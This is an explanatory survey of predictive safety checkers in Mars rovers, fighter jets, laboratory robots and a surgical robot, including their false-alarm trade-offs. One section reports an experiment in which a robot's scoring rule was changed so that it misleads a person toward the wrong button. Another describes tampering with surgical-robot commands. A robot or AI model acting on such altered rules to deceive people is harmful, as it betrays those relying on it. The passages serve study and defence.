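1. Read the command's parameters and check that they are valid.
2. Check that the rover's current state allows the command, including the mission phase and the available power.
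3. Set a time limit.
4. Carry out the command.
5. Send the results and report whether the command succeeded.

NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Command Dictionary* (1996) lists several of Sojourner's operating rules. The rover carried a spectrometer on a small arm at its rear, and the software blocked driving if the arm's position sensor read beyond a set limit, because the rover could have dragged the instrument along the ground. A destination had to be within 10 meters of the rover, or 30 meters in the extended mission. If the main power supply's voltage fell too low, the software would not turn on the electronics heater. The rover could not use any of its motors until the lander had released it, and NASA tied this restriction to the mission phase.

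All these checks are explicit. The software could refuse to drive if too little power was available at that moment, but it did not estimate whether the drive would leave enough power for a later command. It ran the checks immediately before execution, so very little time passed between check and action.

Rejecting one command can make the next one dangerous. If Sojourner rejected a command to retract its spectrometer and then carried out a command to drive, it could damage the instrument. Its software therefore set an error flag whenever a command failed or was invalid, and the rover skipped most commands while any flag was set. Operators put related commands in groups, each starting with a command to clear the flags, so a failure cancelled the rest of its group but the next group could still run. They could also set the rover to ignore particular flags.

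The software raised false alarms during prelaunch testing. Engineers often ran the rover with parts missing, and if they forgot to mark a missing part, the software treated its invalid readings as a problem and overrode their commands. Morrison and Nguyen wrote that "perhaps the biggest complaint" was that the rover "sometimes thinks too much". The engineers could force a device's status to good or failed, and the software would not change it. This override helps when a sensor is wrong, but it also lets operators disable a correct refusal.

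### Predicting the next arm movement on Perseverance

The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, has an arm, a drill, a mast and several instrument covers that could hit one another. It also fires a laser at rocks to analyze their composition, and the laser could hit the rover. The Rover Collision Model, part of its flight software, checks for both problems on board. In NASA's *How the Rover Averts Collisions and Zaps*, Vandi Verma, who designed and programmed the software, writes that it projects the next arm movement and checks for a collision with the rover's body at any point along the way. The arm starts moving only if the software finds no unexpected contact.

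The rule prohibits only unexpected contact because the arm sometimes has to touch the rover, for example to exchange drill bits or store a rock sample. The software recognizes these intended contacts and allows them. When the rover picks rocks for the laser by itself, the software also first removes any targets that could result in a collision.

An incident in March 2022 shows why it helps to run the check on the rover. On sol 374 (a sol is a Martian day), a minor fault stopped the drill and left the arm in front of the rover, touching the rock. The plan for the next morning, sol 375, included a laser shot at a target that the arm now blocked. Operators had sent both days' commands together, so they could not revise the second day's commands after the fault. The collision check rejected the laser shot. A ground simulation that assumed normal drilling would have missed the problem.

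By sol 460 the software had made more than 64,000 checks on Mars, about 140 per sol, without error, according to Verma. The total does not measure how often the software refused a movement, or how many of the refused movements would have been safe. Operators also simulate arm movements on the ground and adjust any that fail the collision check there, so few bad movements should reach the rover.

In 2002, *Efficient sensor/model based on-line collision detection for planetary manipulators* described a collision-checking algorithm that represents the arm and the rover as boxes and prisms. Testing whether two boxes overlap takes much less computation than comparing detailed shapes, which suits a Mars rover's slow processor. The algorithm also checks for collisions with terrain that the rover's stereo cameras have measured. The Rover Collision Model predicts a physical path on board and can refuse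 to carry it out, as the full loop requires, but it predicts only one movement ahead.

### How Perseverance's On-Board Planner predicts a day

The On-Board Planner plans much further ahead. In earlier Mars rover missions, operators on the ground wrote a master sequence that fixed when the rover would wake, drive, heat its instruments and sleep. The extra time and energy they reserved for each activity often went unused. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used 28% less than planned on average.

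With the On-Board Planner, operators send a plan file instead of a master sequence. They specify which activities they want, when each may start, which are optional, and which depend on others. They also set the battery's minimum and maximum charge, and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. Ground software called Copilot produces the file. Copilot uses the same scheduling algorithms as the rover, so operators can see roughly what the rover will do.

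*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains how the planner makes its predictions. The planner gets an estimate of the current battery charge from the rover's power software and projects it forward as a timeline. Activities, heating, waking up and going to sleep all change the timeline. Other timelines cover peak power and the number of command sequences that can run at once. The planner also predicts how much data the activities will produce, which operators can constrain too.

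To schedule an activity, the planner starts with the periods that the operators allow and removes any in which the activity would break a limit. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the battery timeline shows the charge falling to 45% before the rover goes to sleep, and the operators' minimum is 40%. An extra activity that uses 8 percentage points would lower the charge to 37%, so the planner cannot place it before the sleep period. It might fit afterwards, once the rover's generator has recharged the battery.

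The planner schedules activities one at a time, highest priority first, and does not reconsider earlier choices. This saves computation but can leave out activities that would have fitted in a different arrangement. Heating is hard to plan because a cold motor needs more energy and a longer warm-up. To simplify the problem, the planner divides the day into intervals of 10 or 15 minutes and assumes a constant temperature in each.

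In its first year, the planner took six seconds on average to produce a schedule, though it could take tens of seconds. The rover's state can change while the planner is calculating, so the planner does not schedule new activities to start in the short period immediately ahead. A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and checks whether each activity can start. It can bring an activity forward if the rover is idle, or delay it if an instrument is still too cold. If the delay becomes too long, the controller cancels the start and the planner tries to find another time for the activity. These checks shorten the gap between checking an activity and starting it, without requiring the slower planner to run every second.

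The plan file can also contain ordering rules. Operators can require one activity to succeed, or just to finish, before another starts. Parjan and Gaines tested a chain of four activities, A to D, in which C could not run because an earlier activity had taken too long. D could not run either when it required C to have finished, but it ran normally when it required C to have finished or not to have been scheduled. A badly chosen dependency can therefore let one refused activity block others. If a dependency refers to an activity that does not appear in the current plan or the last two, the software treats that condition as unmet, even if the condition was that the activity should not have happened. This is cautious, but it means that a mistyped reference in the plan file could stop an activity from running.

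### What moved to the rover and what stayed on Earth

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new ways of operating the rover. In the paper, "Simple Planner" means the On-Board Planner and its ground tools.

| Function | With a master sequence | With the On-Board Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing constraints on the plan | Checks on the ground | Software on the rover, using the plan file |
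| Timing and order of activities | Fixed on the ground, with extra time added | Chosen on the rover within operators' limits |
| Heating, waking and sleeping | Planned on the ground | Managed on the rover |
| Using leftover energy and time | Not possible | Possible on the rover |
| Writing the commands inside an activity | Ground team | Ground team |

The last row limits what the planner can check. The planner treats an activity as a block that takes a certain time and uses certain resources, then starts the command sequence that the ground team wrote for it. If one of those commands would move the arm into a rock, the planner has no model that would let it detect this, so it relies on other software, including the collision check.

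The constraints in the plan file are also only a small part of the mission's operating rules. Perseverance had about 800 flight rules, and ground software checked about 60 of them automatically around the time of landing. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the checking as "heavily manual", with each team responsible for its own checks. Moving battery limits and activity dependencies to the rover left the other rules on the ground, and some of them may be difficult to automate at all.

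The full simulation of the commands happens on Earth, where operators test each set before sending it. They use SSIM, a detailed simulator that runs a version of the rover's own flight software. Hazelrig and colleagues say this was new for a Mars mission's daily planning. When the planner was new, one of the criteria for returning to the old master sequence was a problem with SSIM that left a gap in command checking.

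The planner made ground simulation harder, because the same plan file can lead to different schedules depending on conditions on Mars. The original idea was to simulate many possible days and prevent the bad outcomes, but the team later decided to simulate only the most likely day and deal with real problems as they arose. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because operating practices greatly reduce the number of possible days. For example, cameras mostly work in daylight, and the rover does not make certain kinds of drives at midnight. The rover also has other protections if the simulation misses something.

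Those protections, such as checks on conflicting activities and monitors for power, battery charge and temperature, existed before the planner. Gaines says they also guard against human command errors. The planner cannot change the rover's scheduled communication periods, and its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as requests from Earth. This resembles Simplex in that a simpler layer can protect the rover from a more capable layer's bad decisions, but Gaines does not describe a proof that a safe fallback always exists.

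### The On-Board Planner's record

In its first year of normal operations, the planner ran more than 200 plans covering over 350 sols. Those plans contained more than 22,000 activities, including more than 7,000 that operators had requested and others such as heating. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 meters of extra driving, including 75 meters on a single drive. Hazelrig and colleagues report that, as of March 2025, the team had not gone back to master sequences for normal planning, though it still needed them for safe mode and software updates. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reviews the system after two years of operations.

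These results show that a slow flight computer can predict a day's energy use well enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the reports do not give the number of times the planner stopped an activity that would have broken a rule. The people reporting the benefits also built or operated the system.

Five incidents in the first year involved flaws in the planner's software, and two of them led to lost activities. In one, the rover activated a plan through an orbiter's radio link, which was unusual, and the software rejected the entire plan file. Testing before deployment had found 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in software and handled others with workarounds, which could add a flight rule for operators on the ground to remember.

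The planner also sometimes drops activities unnecessarily. If its thermal model predicts a long warm-up, it may delay an activity until it no longer fits in the time the operators allowed, even though the rover could have done it. Hazelrig and colleagues call this equivalent of a false alarm a "nuisance dropped activity". Operators worked around it by adding an artificial activity that made the rover wake up and start heating earlier. Later tools automated some of this work so that operators did not need to understand the planner's behavior in detail.

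Some of the trouble comes from models that disagree. In 2025 the Perseverance mission was still using three power models that the team had not reconciled. The ground model was so cautious that optional activities often ran on Mars even when it predicted too little energy for them. On the rover, workarounds for limited hardware reduced the margins, sometimes below zero, in ways operators could not see. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover could then seem to break the laws of physics. The error bounds in the theory assume that somebody knows how far the model can be from reality, which the Perseverance team has to find out as part of its daily work.

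### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground, which can happen when a pilot becomes disoriented, concentrates on a target for too long, or loses consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014, after years of development with NASA and Lockheed Martin. The aircraft carries everything the system needs in flight, including a stored map of terrain heights.

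Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard to recover. It compares this path with the terrain ahead, plus a safety margin. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path is about to touch the margin. The system then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS receives no command sequence to simulate, so it monitors implicitly by simulating a backup maneuver. Its stored map shows only the ground, so it cannot prevent collisions with other aircraft.

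The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked avoiding nuisance activations (their term for false alarms) above recovering the aircraft because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A sudden pull-up during an attack or in close formation could spoil the mission or cause an accident. Pilots can also switch the system off, and they would lose its protection if frequent interruptions led them to do so. Since low flying is common and real emergencies are rare, even a small false alarm rate could produce more unnecessary recoveries than rescues.

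The solution was to delay the recovery maneuver until almost the last moment. A conscious pilot who has noticed the ground will normally pull up before then, so an activation at that point is unlikely to be a nuisance. However, the delay leaves less room for errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position or the predicted recovery.

Flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Such tests can show whether the system starts the maneuver in time and whether the aircraft clears the ground by the expected distance. They are less suited to measuring nuisance activations, because test pilots deliberately fly toward the ground, while the nuisance rate depends on how pilots fly on ordinary missions.

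The Air Force also counts saves, incidents in which Auto GCAS recovered an aircraft that would otherwise have crashed. By the early 2020s, the system had saved more than ten pilots. In 2016, the Air Force released the cockpit recording of one save, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived until the system pulled it up. That recovery is hard to explain in any other way, so a few such cases are strong evidence that the system can save lives.

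A count of Auto GCAS saves leaves out unnecessary activations and crashes that happened because the system was off or reacted too late. Counting a save also requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious and harder if the pilot was already starting to pull up. To estimate how much Auto GCAS reduces the risk, the Air Force would have to compare ground collisions per flight hour on similar missions with and without it. To judge whether the designers achieved their first two priorities, it would also need to count nuisance activations over those same hours.

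## Laboratory experiments with robots that simulate their own next actions

In 2014 Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and several colleagues began a series of experiments with robots that simulate their own next move. Each robot has a predictive simulator and explicit rules. Its software lists possible next actions instead of receiving a command sequence, and the simulator tries each action before the robot moves. In some of the experiments, the same robots did the same task with and without the simulator, a comparison that the records of spacecraft and aircraft lack.

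### The consequence engine

Winfield calls the simulator and the software around it a consequence engine. The simulator contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot, and a copy of the robot's real controller. With this copy, the simulated robot reacts as the real one would, for example by swerving when its sensors detect a wall. The engine repeats the following cycle:

1. A tracking system measures where the robot and other moving objects are, and the engine sets the simulator to match.
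2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one possible action while the other objects move as their models predict.
3. An evaluator scores the outcome.
4. The engine resets the simulator to the starting scene and tries the next action.
5. After the last action, a set of rules uses the scores to rule out or rank the actions, and the robot's ordinary controller selects one.

The ordinary controller runs the whole time and would still work if the engine were switched off. Winfield (2014) argues in *Robots with Internal Models* that the engine therefore cannot make a robot less safe. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is only more cautious than necessary. If it wrongly accepts an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done anyway.

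This argument considers the two errors separately, but they can occur together. If the engine wrongly rejects the safe action the controller would have selected and wrongly accepts a dangerous one, the controller may take the dangerous action, which it would not have done without the engine. The argument also assumes that the engine only blocks actions, but in several of the experiments it sent the robot toward danger by design.

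The first robots were e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used Stage, an open-source simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine ran two cycles a second, so each cycle had time for about 300 seconds of simulated motion. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each, during which the robot could travel at most 1 meter.

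The Stage simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over Wi-Fi. The experiments therefore test the checking method, but not whether a small robot could carry the computer this method needs. In his Robohub article, Winfield describes the simulator as "logically" inside the robot.

### How the published scores select an action

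Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
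| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

Under the rule, the robot first compares the scores in the person's column. If they were all equal, nothing the robot did would affect the person, and it would take an action that was safe for itself. Here they differ, so the robot selects the action with the lowest danger to the person. It turns right and bumps into the person, accepting a danger of 4 to itself to reduce the person's danger from 10 to 4.

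A different rule would select a different action from the same four predictions, and only the few lines of code that compare the scores would need to change. A plain safety rule would use only the robot's column, so it would allow the robot to turn left or stand still, and the controller would pick whichever suited its task. Winfield suggests that the engine could also block actions forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers the safety of personal care robots. If a regulation banned all contact with people, the robot could not turn right, and the person would fall into the hole even though the simulator had predicted it.

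The real robot had more options than the four in the table. Its engine considered driving to each of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. A formula gave better scores to points nearer the goal. If the simulation predicted that another robot was in danger, a second formula, which carried more weight, favored points that would bring the robot closer to the one in danger.

### Keeping another robot out of a hole

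The 2014 experiments took place in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 meters. The hole was a 60-centimeter square that existed only in software. A second e-puck played the person and drove straight toward the hole, which it had no information about. The rescuer could divert the other robot only by driving into its path, which would trigger that robot's own obstacle avoidance.

In the first trial, the rescuer was alone, and it avoided the hole in every run. In the second, it kept the other robot out of the hole in every run and then continued to its own goal. Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs in either trial, so it is hard to judge how reliable the robot was.

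The third trial added a second robot as a proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14. In those 14 runs, it had time to save at least one, but it started toward one robot, turned toward the other, and reached neither in time.

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes the dithering to the engine's half-second cycle. The engine starts each cycle with no memory of its previous choice, so a slight change in the scores can reverse the decision. Starting afresh also helps the robot, because the engine predicts that the other robots will drive in a straight line, which they do only roughly, and new measurements correct the prediction twice a second. A better design might update the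 predictions just as often but require a stronger reason to abandon a rescue.

The successful rescues depended partly on luck. Small differences in starting positions and times sometimes made the engine detect one robot's danger first, which settled the choice. The team left out a rule for choosing which robot to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But a rule to finish whichever rescue the robot had started would not have required judging which robot mattered more, and it might have prevented many of the failures.

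### The corridor experiment

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the engine purely for safety. An e-puck had to travel 2 meters along a corridor 1 meter wide while five others moved around in it. The rule was that no other robot should come within 22 centimeters of it. They compared the engine with a reactive controller that drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimeters away. They ran each controller 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation, using the same starting positions for both controllers.

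| Average per run | Reactive, real robots | With engine, real robots | Reactive, simulated | With engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

On real robots, the engine reduced the time spent too close to others by more than 90%, but the robot travelled 37% farther and took 61% longer. Winfield's 2018 summary on Robohub, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, describes the remaining danger as zero. This is nearly true of the simulated runs but not of the real ones, in which the robot with the engine spent about six times as large a share of its time in danger. In the simulated runs, the world followed the same simulator rules that the engine used for its predictions, so anyone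 who tests a checker only in simulation may also overestimate how well it works.

The engine also had an advantage in the comparison because it received every robot's position from a motion-capture system. The reactive robot avoided actual collisions, but its infrared sensors could not detect another robot 22 centimeters away, so it could not follow the rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tracking data rather than from simulation. Separating the two effects would have required a third controller that used the same data without simulating.

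In a crowded corridor, a long enough simulation will predict that almost any action eventually leads to danger, leaving the robot with no safe options. Blum and colleagues therefore let the simulation horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe prediction, the engine extended the horizon by 50% the next time it simulated that action. After a dangerous one, it shortened the horizon by 20% and immediately reran the simulation.

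Simulating less time ahead can make a robot accept a command it would otherwise have refused, because the danger may lie beyond the end of the simulation. A robot that repeats its check every half second will have more chances to react than one that checks a stored sequence only once, before starting.

The team also measured how far the simulator's predictions were from the robots' real paths. Longer predictions had larger errors. The team blamed most of the error on the tracking system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees.

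In the corridor experiment, only one robot had a simulation engine. Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a follow-up in which two robots with engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would keep going straight. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned the same way at once and got in each other's way, as pedestrians sometimes do on a sidewalk, before getting past. Each robot's prediction was wrong because the other was also making predictions. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

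### An ethical layer on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimeters tall. One Nao played the person, and the other had an "ethical layer" that checked that robot's possible actions about once a second. The 3-by-2.5-meter arena had two destinations, A and B, and the experimenters designated one of them as dangerous.

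The layer evaluated at most five actions: going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points on the person's predicted path. It estimated the person's destination from the direction of their gaze and assumed a straight path there. Its simulation, which was much simpler than Stage, extended both robots' paths and assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a meter of each other.

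The layer then scored each predicted outcome. If *d* is the distance in meters between the person's final position and the danger, the person's safety score is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimeters away, and 0.92 at 50 centimeters. The layer treated the person as safe if the score was above 0.75, which means a distance of more than about 36 centimeters. The robot's own safety and its obedience to orders counted only if the person was safe by this measure. These priorities follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival last. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws as a convenient test, without claiming that real robots should follow them.

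| Experiment | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot's own goal is the dangerous place | It goes to the safe place |
| Obedience | The person orders it to the dangerous place | It obeys |
| Human safety | The person walks toward the dangerous place | It blocks the way, then resumes its task |
| Safety against obedience | As above, but the person has ordered the robot elsewhere | It blocks the way first, then obeys |

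The published plots show five trials of each experiment, and the robot followed the expected priorities. When it rescued the person, it went closer to the danger than the person did. The robot could walk at 8 centimeters per second and the person at 3, which gave the robot more opportunities to intercept. The layer switched actions only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that noise in the scores would not cause needless changes. The e-puck had no such protection against dithering.

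In later tests, Winfield and colleagues made the robot's model of the person adjustable. The robot could call out "danger!", and if the person answered that they had understood, it marked them as responsible and let them continue. The robot still used the same scoring rule but now predicted the person's behavior differently.

A simple rule can still have effects its designers did not expect. An earlier version of the Nao study, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), included two people walking toward separate dangers at different speeds. A sensible rescuer would try to stop the faster person first and then the slower one. The robot went to the slower person because the layer picked the single action with the best total score and could not plan one rescue after another. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that they had not foreseen this and that some would consider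 it unethical.

Their solution was to verify the layer's decisions mathematically before using it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already applied this approach to the engine from the hole experiments in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), they rebuilt the engine as a software agent and examined it with a model checker, a program that searches through another program's possible behaviors. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that, to do this, they replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how serious each outcome was and who suffered it. This kind of check can show that the software always picks the right action given its predictions, but not that the predictions are right. Winfield acknowledged in 2014 that fully validating such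 a robot might be impossible.

### From single actions to long sequences

In the e-puck experiments, each simulation kept the robot on one action for the whole simulated period. A real robot can change its action along the way, which multiplies the number of possible paths. Choosing from 30 actions at each of three moments gives 27,000 paths, but the engine could simulate only about 30 in the time available. Blum and colleagues list this growth as an unsolved problem.

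Checking an operator's command sequence would avoid the problem, because the checker would simulate only the path the operator wrote. But the prediction would have to stay accurate for much longer. The e-pucks never relied on a prediction for more than 15 seconds and measured everything again twice a second, so their success is weak evidence that a checker could predict a rover's state hours ahead.

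The robots also had very good information from cameras around the arena, which tracked every robot, with almost no measurement noise in the corridor experiment. The e-puck's engine had a map programmed in advance and could not respond if the surroundings changed. In the corridor experiment, the engine had a copy of the software that controlled the other robots. Blum and colleagues point out that simple models can predict pedestrians in some situations, such as a panicking crowd, but none of these experiments tested the engine on people. A robot that relied on its own camera would make larger errors, and processing the images would compete with the simulator for computing time.

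Recent work has extended the idea more than it has repeated the experiments. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework that judges a robot's behavior over a whole path by keeping a running total of its deviations from acceptable behavior, called "mechanical guilt". This total could reveal a series of small deviations that a check on each action would allow. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) uses a trained model instead of a physics simulator to estimate the risk of a robot arm's task. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. The paper's evaluation used simulated descriptions of tasks, so it does not show whether the experiments with physical robots would succeed elsewhere.

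### Changing the rules to cause harm

A consequence engine can use any scoring rule, including a harmful one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the Nao ethical layer and a game similar to the shell game. The robot knew which of the arena's two buttons was the right one, but the person, again played by a Nao, did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one.

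The layer predicted where each action would leave the robot and the person, then gave both a score that rose with their distance from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code to make three versions of the robot.

| Version | What the layer maximizes | If the person heads for the right button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Does not interfere | Points to the right one |
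| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The negative of the person's score | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The paper reports three runs of each case. More runs would add little, because the aim was to show that the change is possible and easy. The experiment shows that better predictions also make a robot more capable of harm if somebody changes the rules. It does not test how well such a robot would deceive people, because the Nao playing the person always followed the robot's advice.

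The objection also applies to ordinary safety checks. Anyone who can lower a rover's minimum battery charge from 20% to zero can disable that rule without touching the simulator. A checker that can only refuse commands gives an attacker less power than the ethical layer, which can also choose an action and make the robot carry it out. But an attacker could still use such a checker to block every option except a harmful one.

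Winfield at first thought that a technical defense against misuse would be enough. In *the dark side of ethical robots*, he argued that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and suggested that each robot should get a cryptographic ticket from a secure server before using its ethical functions. He was more doubtful in his paper with Vanderelst, which calls authentication feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers, and concludes that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. A server could detect changes made to a robot's rules after it left the factory, but it would be little help against a manufacturer that wrote harmful rules and also ran the server.

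By 2018 Winfield had changed his mind about the benefits of robots that weigh ethical consequences for themselves. In *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, published on Robohub, he wrote that even with strong governance he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. He still wanted designers to minimize the harm robots can do. In 2025 he noted that no robots that make ethical decisions were in real-world use.

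## Experiments that feed robots faulty or malicious commands

A direct way to test a checker is to send the robot bad commands on purpose and count how many the checker stops. Two research teams did this with robot arms. A University of Illinois team tampered with a surgical robot's commands to test a checker that had a predictive model and explicit limits on movement. A University of British Columbia team put programming mistakes into laboratory robots' scripts to test a checker that had explicit rules and an optional simulator. The surgical checker predicted a thousandth of a second ahead and the laboratory checker examined a single action at a time, so neither simulated a whole command sequence in advance.

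### The surgical robot's own checks

RAVEN II is an open-source robot for research on remote surgery. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, which sends the desired position of the instrument over a network. Every millisecond, the robot's control software calculates the joint and motor positions that would put the instrument there, and then the torque each motor needs. An interface board passes the commands to the motor controllers, and the motors pull cables that move the arms.

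The robot already had several safety mechanisms. The brakes release only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal. The control software also compares each motor command with a fixed limit before sending it. If a command exceeds the limit, the software stops sending a regular "I'm alive" signal to a separate safety processor, which then puts the robot into an emergency stop.

In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) identified two weaknesses in the software check. It limits the size of a command but takes no account of the command's effect on the arm, which also depends on the arm's position and speed. It also runs before the command leaves the control computer, so it cannot detect later changes to the command.

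The team tested two kinds of tampering. An attacker who already has access to the control computer changes either the surgeon's inputs after the control software receives them or the motor commands after they pass the safety check. The altered commands kept their normal format, so checking the format would not reveal them. On the real robot, tampering made the arm jump a few millimeters within a few milliseconds, and some of the jumps broke its cables. During an operation, such a jump could tear the patient's tissue.

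Small, brief errors were mostly harmless because the robot's feedback controller, which compares the motors' measured and desired positions in every cycle, corrected them before they moved the instrument. Errors that were large enough, or lasted long enough, to overwhelm this correction were dangerous. The arm had often already jumped by the time the robot's own checks reacted.

### Predicting the next millisecond

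The Illinois team built a model of the arm's motion so that they could stop a bad command before the arm moved. The model has two sets of differential equations, one for the motors and one for the joints, which give each part's acceleration from the torque on it, its current position and speed, and physical properties such as its mass. The team took the masses, inertias and centers of mass from the arm's computer-aided design files and tuned the other coefficients by hand until the model moved like the real arm.

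The program turns accelerations into a prediction with Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such equations step by step. If *x* is a joint's position, *v* its speed, *a* its acceleration and *h* the length of a step, the prediction for the next step is

*v*(next) = *v* + *h*·*a*

*x*(next) = *x* + *h*·*v*.

Here *h* is 1 millisecond, the same as the robot's control cycle. Calculating a step took 0.011 milliseconds on average, about 1% of each cycle. The team also tried the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the equations several times per step. It took 0.032 milliseconds and was not clearly more accurate.

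The model is small partly because it covers only three of the arm's seven joints, two that rotate and one that slides. These three mostly determine where the instrument's tip is, and the other four mostly determine which way it points. A command that twisted the instrument without moving its tip could therefore do harm that the model would not predict.

On average, the model's joint positions were off by 1.0 and 1.4 degrees for the rotating joints and 1.3 millimeters for the sliding one. That last error is larger than the 1-millimeter jump the detector is meant to catch, but the detector uses the predicted change from one step to the next, so a steady offset in position mostly cancels out. The prediction error also has very little time to grow in a single step, unlike the error over the longer sequences in the theory. Because the detector predicts only one step ahead, it covers only sudden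 danger. A series of commands that slowly pushed the instrument into the wrong tissue could pass the check at every step.

The 1-millimeter limit came from expert surgeons, who considered a larger jump within 1 to 2 milliseconds unsafe. To turn this limit into thresholds for the model's variables, the team ran the model 600 times without faults, along two paths, and measured how quickly each variable changed. They set the thresholds between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles of these measurements so that a few noisy readings would not determine them.

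If the percentiles refer to individual readings, one or two normal readings in every thousand would exceed a threshold. The control loop runs a thousand times a second, so a detector that checked only one variable would raise a false alarm about once a second. To reduce false alarms, the team checked motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed together, and raised an alert only if all three exceeded their thresholds. After an alert, the software can keep the arm in its previous safe state or trigger an emergency stop.

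### Detections and false alarms

The team simulated tampering with the surgeon's inputs 1,925 times and with the motor commands 1,361 times, and compared the new detector with the robot's existing checks.

| Tampering | Checker | Dangerous jumps detected | False positives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | Dynamic model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
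| Motor commands | Dynamic model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The model helped most when the attacker changed the surgeon's inputs. The robot's existing checks missed nearly half of the jumps in these attacks, and the model caught 152 of the ones they missed. It also caught 84 jumps from altered motor commands that the existing checks missed. The existing checks caught 13 jumps that the model missed, all from altered inputs, so there is some value in keeping both.

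Overall accuracy rose by much less, because most runs were harmless and the model stopped more of those too. The published rates imply that about 380 of the 1,925 runs with altered inputs would have caused a jump, and that the model raised roughly 530 alerts across all 1,925 runs, about 190 of them false. If each alert triggered an emergency stop, more than a third of the stops would have interrupted the surgeon unnecessarily.

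Even this does not give a false alarm rate for ordinary surgery, because the harmless runs in the test also involved tampering, just without dangerous effects. A hospital would want to know how often the detector stops the robot when nobody has tampered with anything. Attacks on surgical robots are presumably very rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct alarms, a problem the designers of Auto GCAS also faced.

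The simulation also used the same dynamic model as the detector. The team repeated representative tests on the real robot to confirm that it behaved consistently with the simulation, but the detector may still do worse on a physical arm, as the e-puck with a consequence engine did in the corridor experiment.

A fixed limit on jumps also does not adjust to what the surgeon is trying to do. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, addressed this with a monitor that first identifies the current surgical gesture from the robot's movements, then looks for errors specific to that gesture. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 for accidental or malicious faults and 0.76 for human errors. The 2016 detector scored 0.75 for altered inputs and 0.89 for altered motor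 commands, but it was tested on different data, so these scores do not show which works better.

### The time-of-check gap

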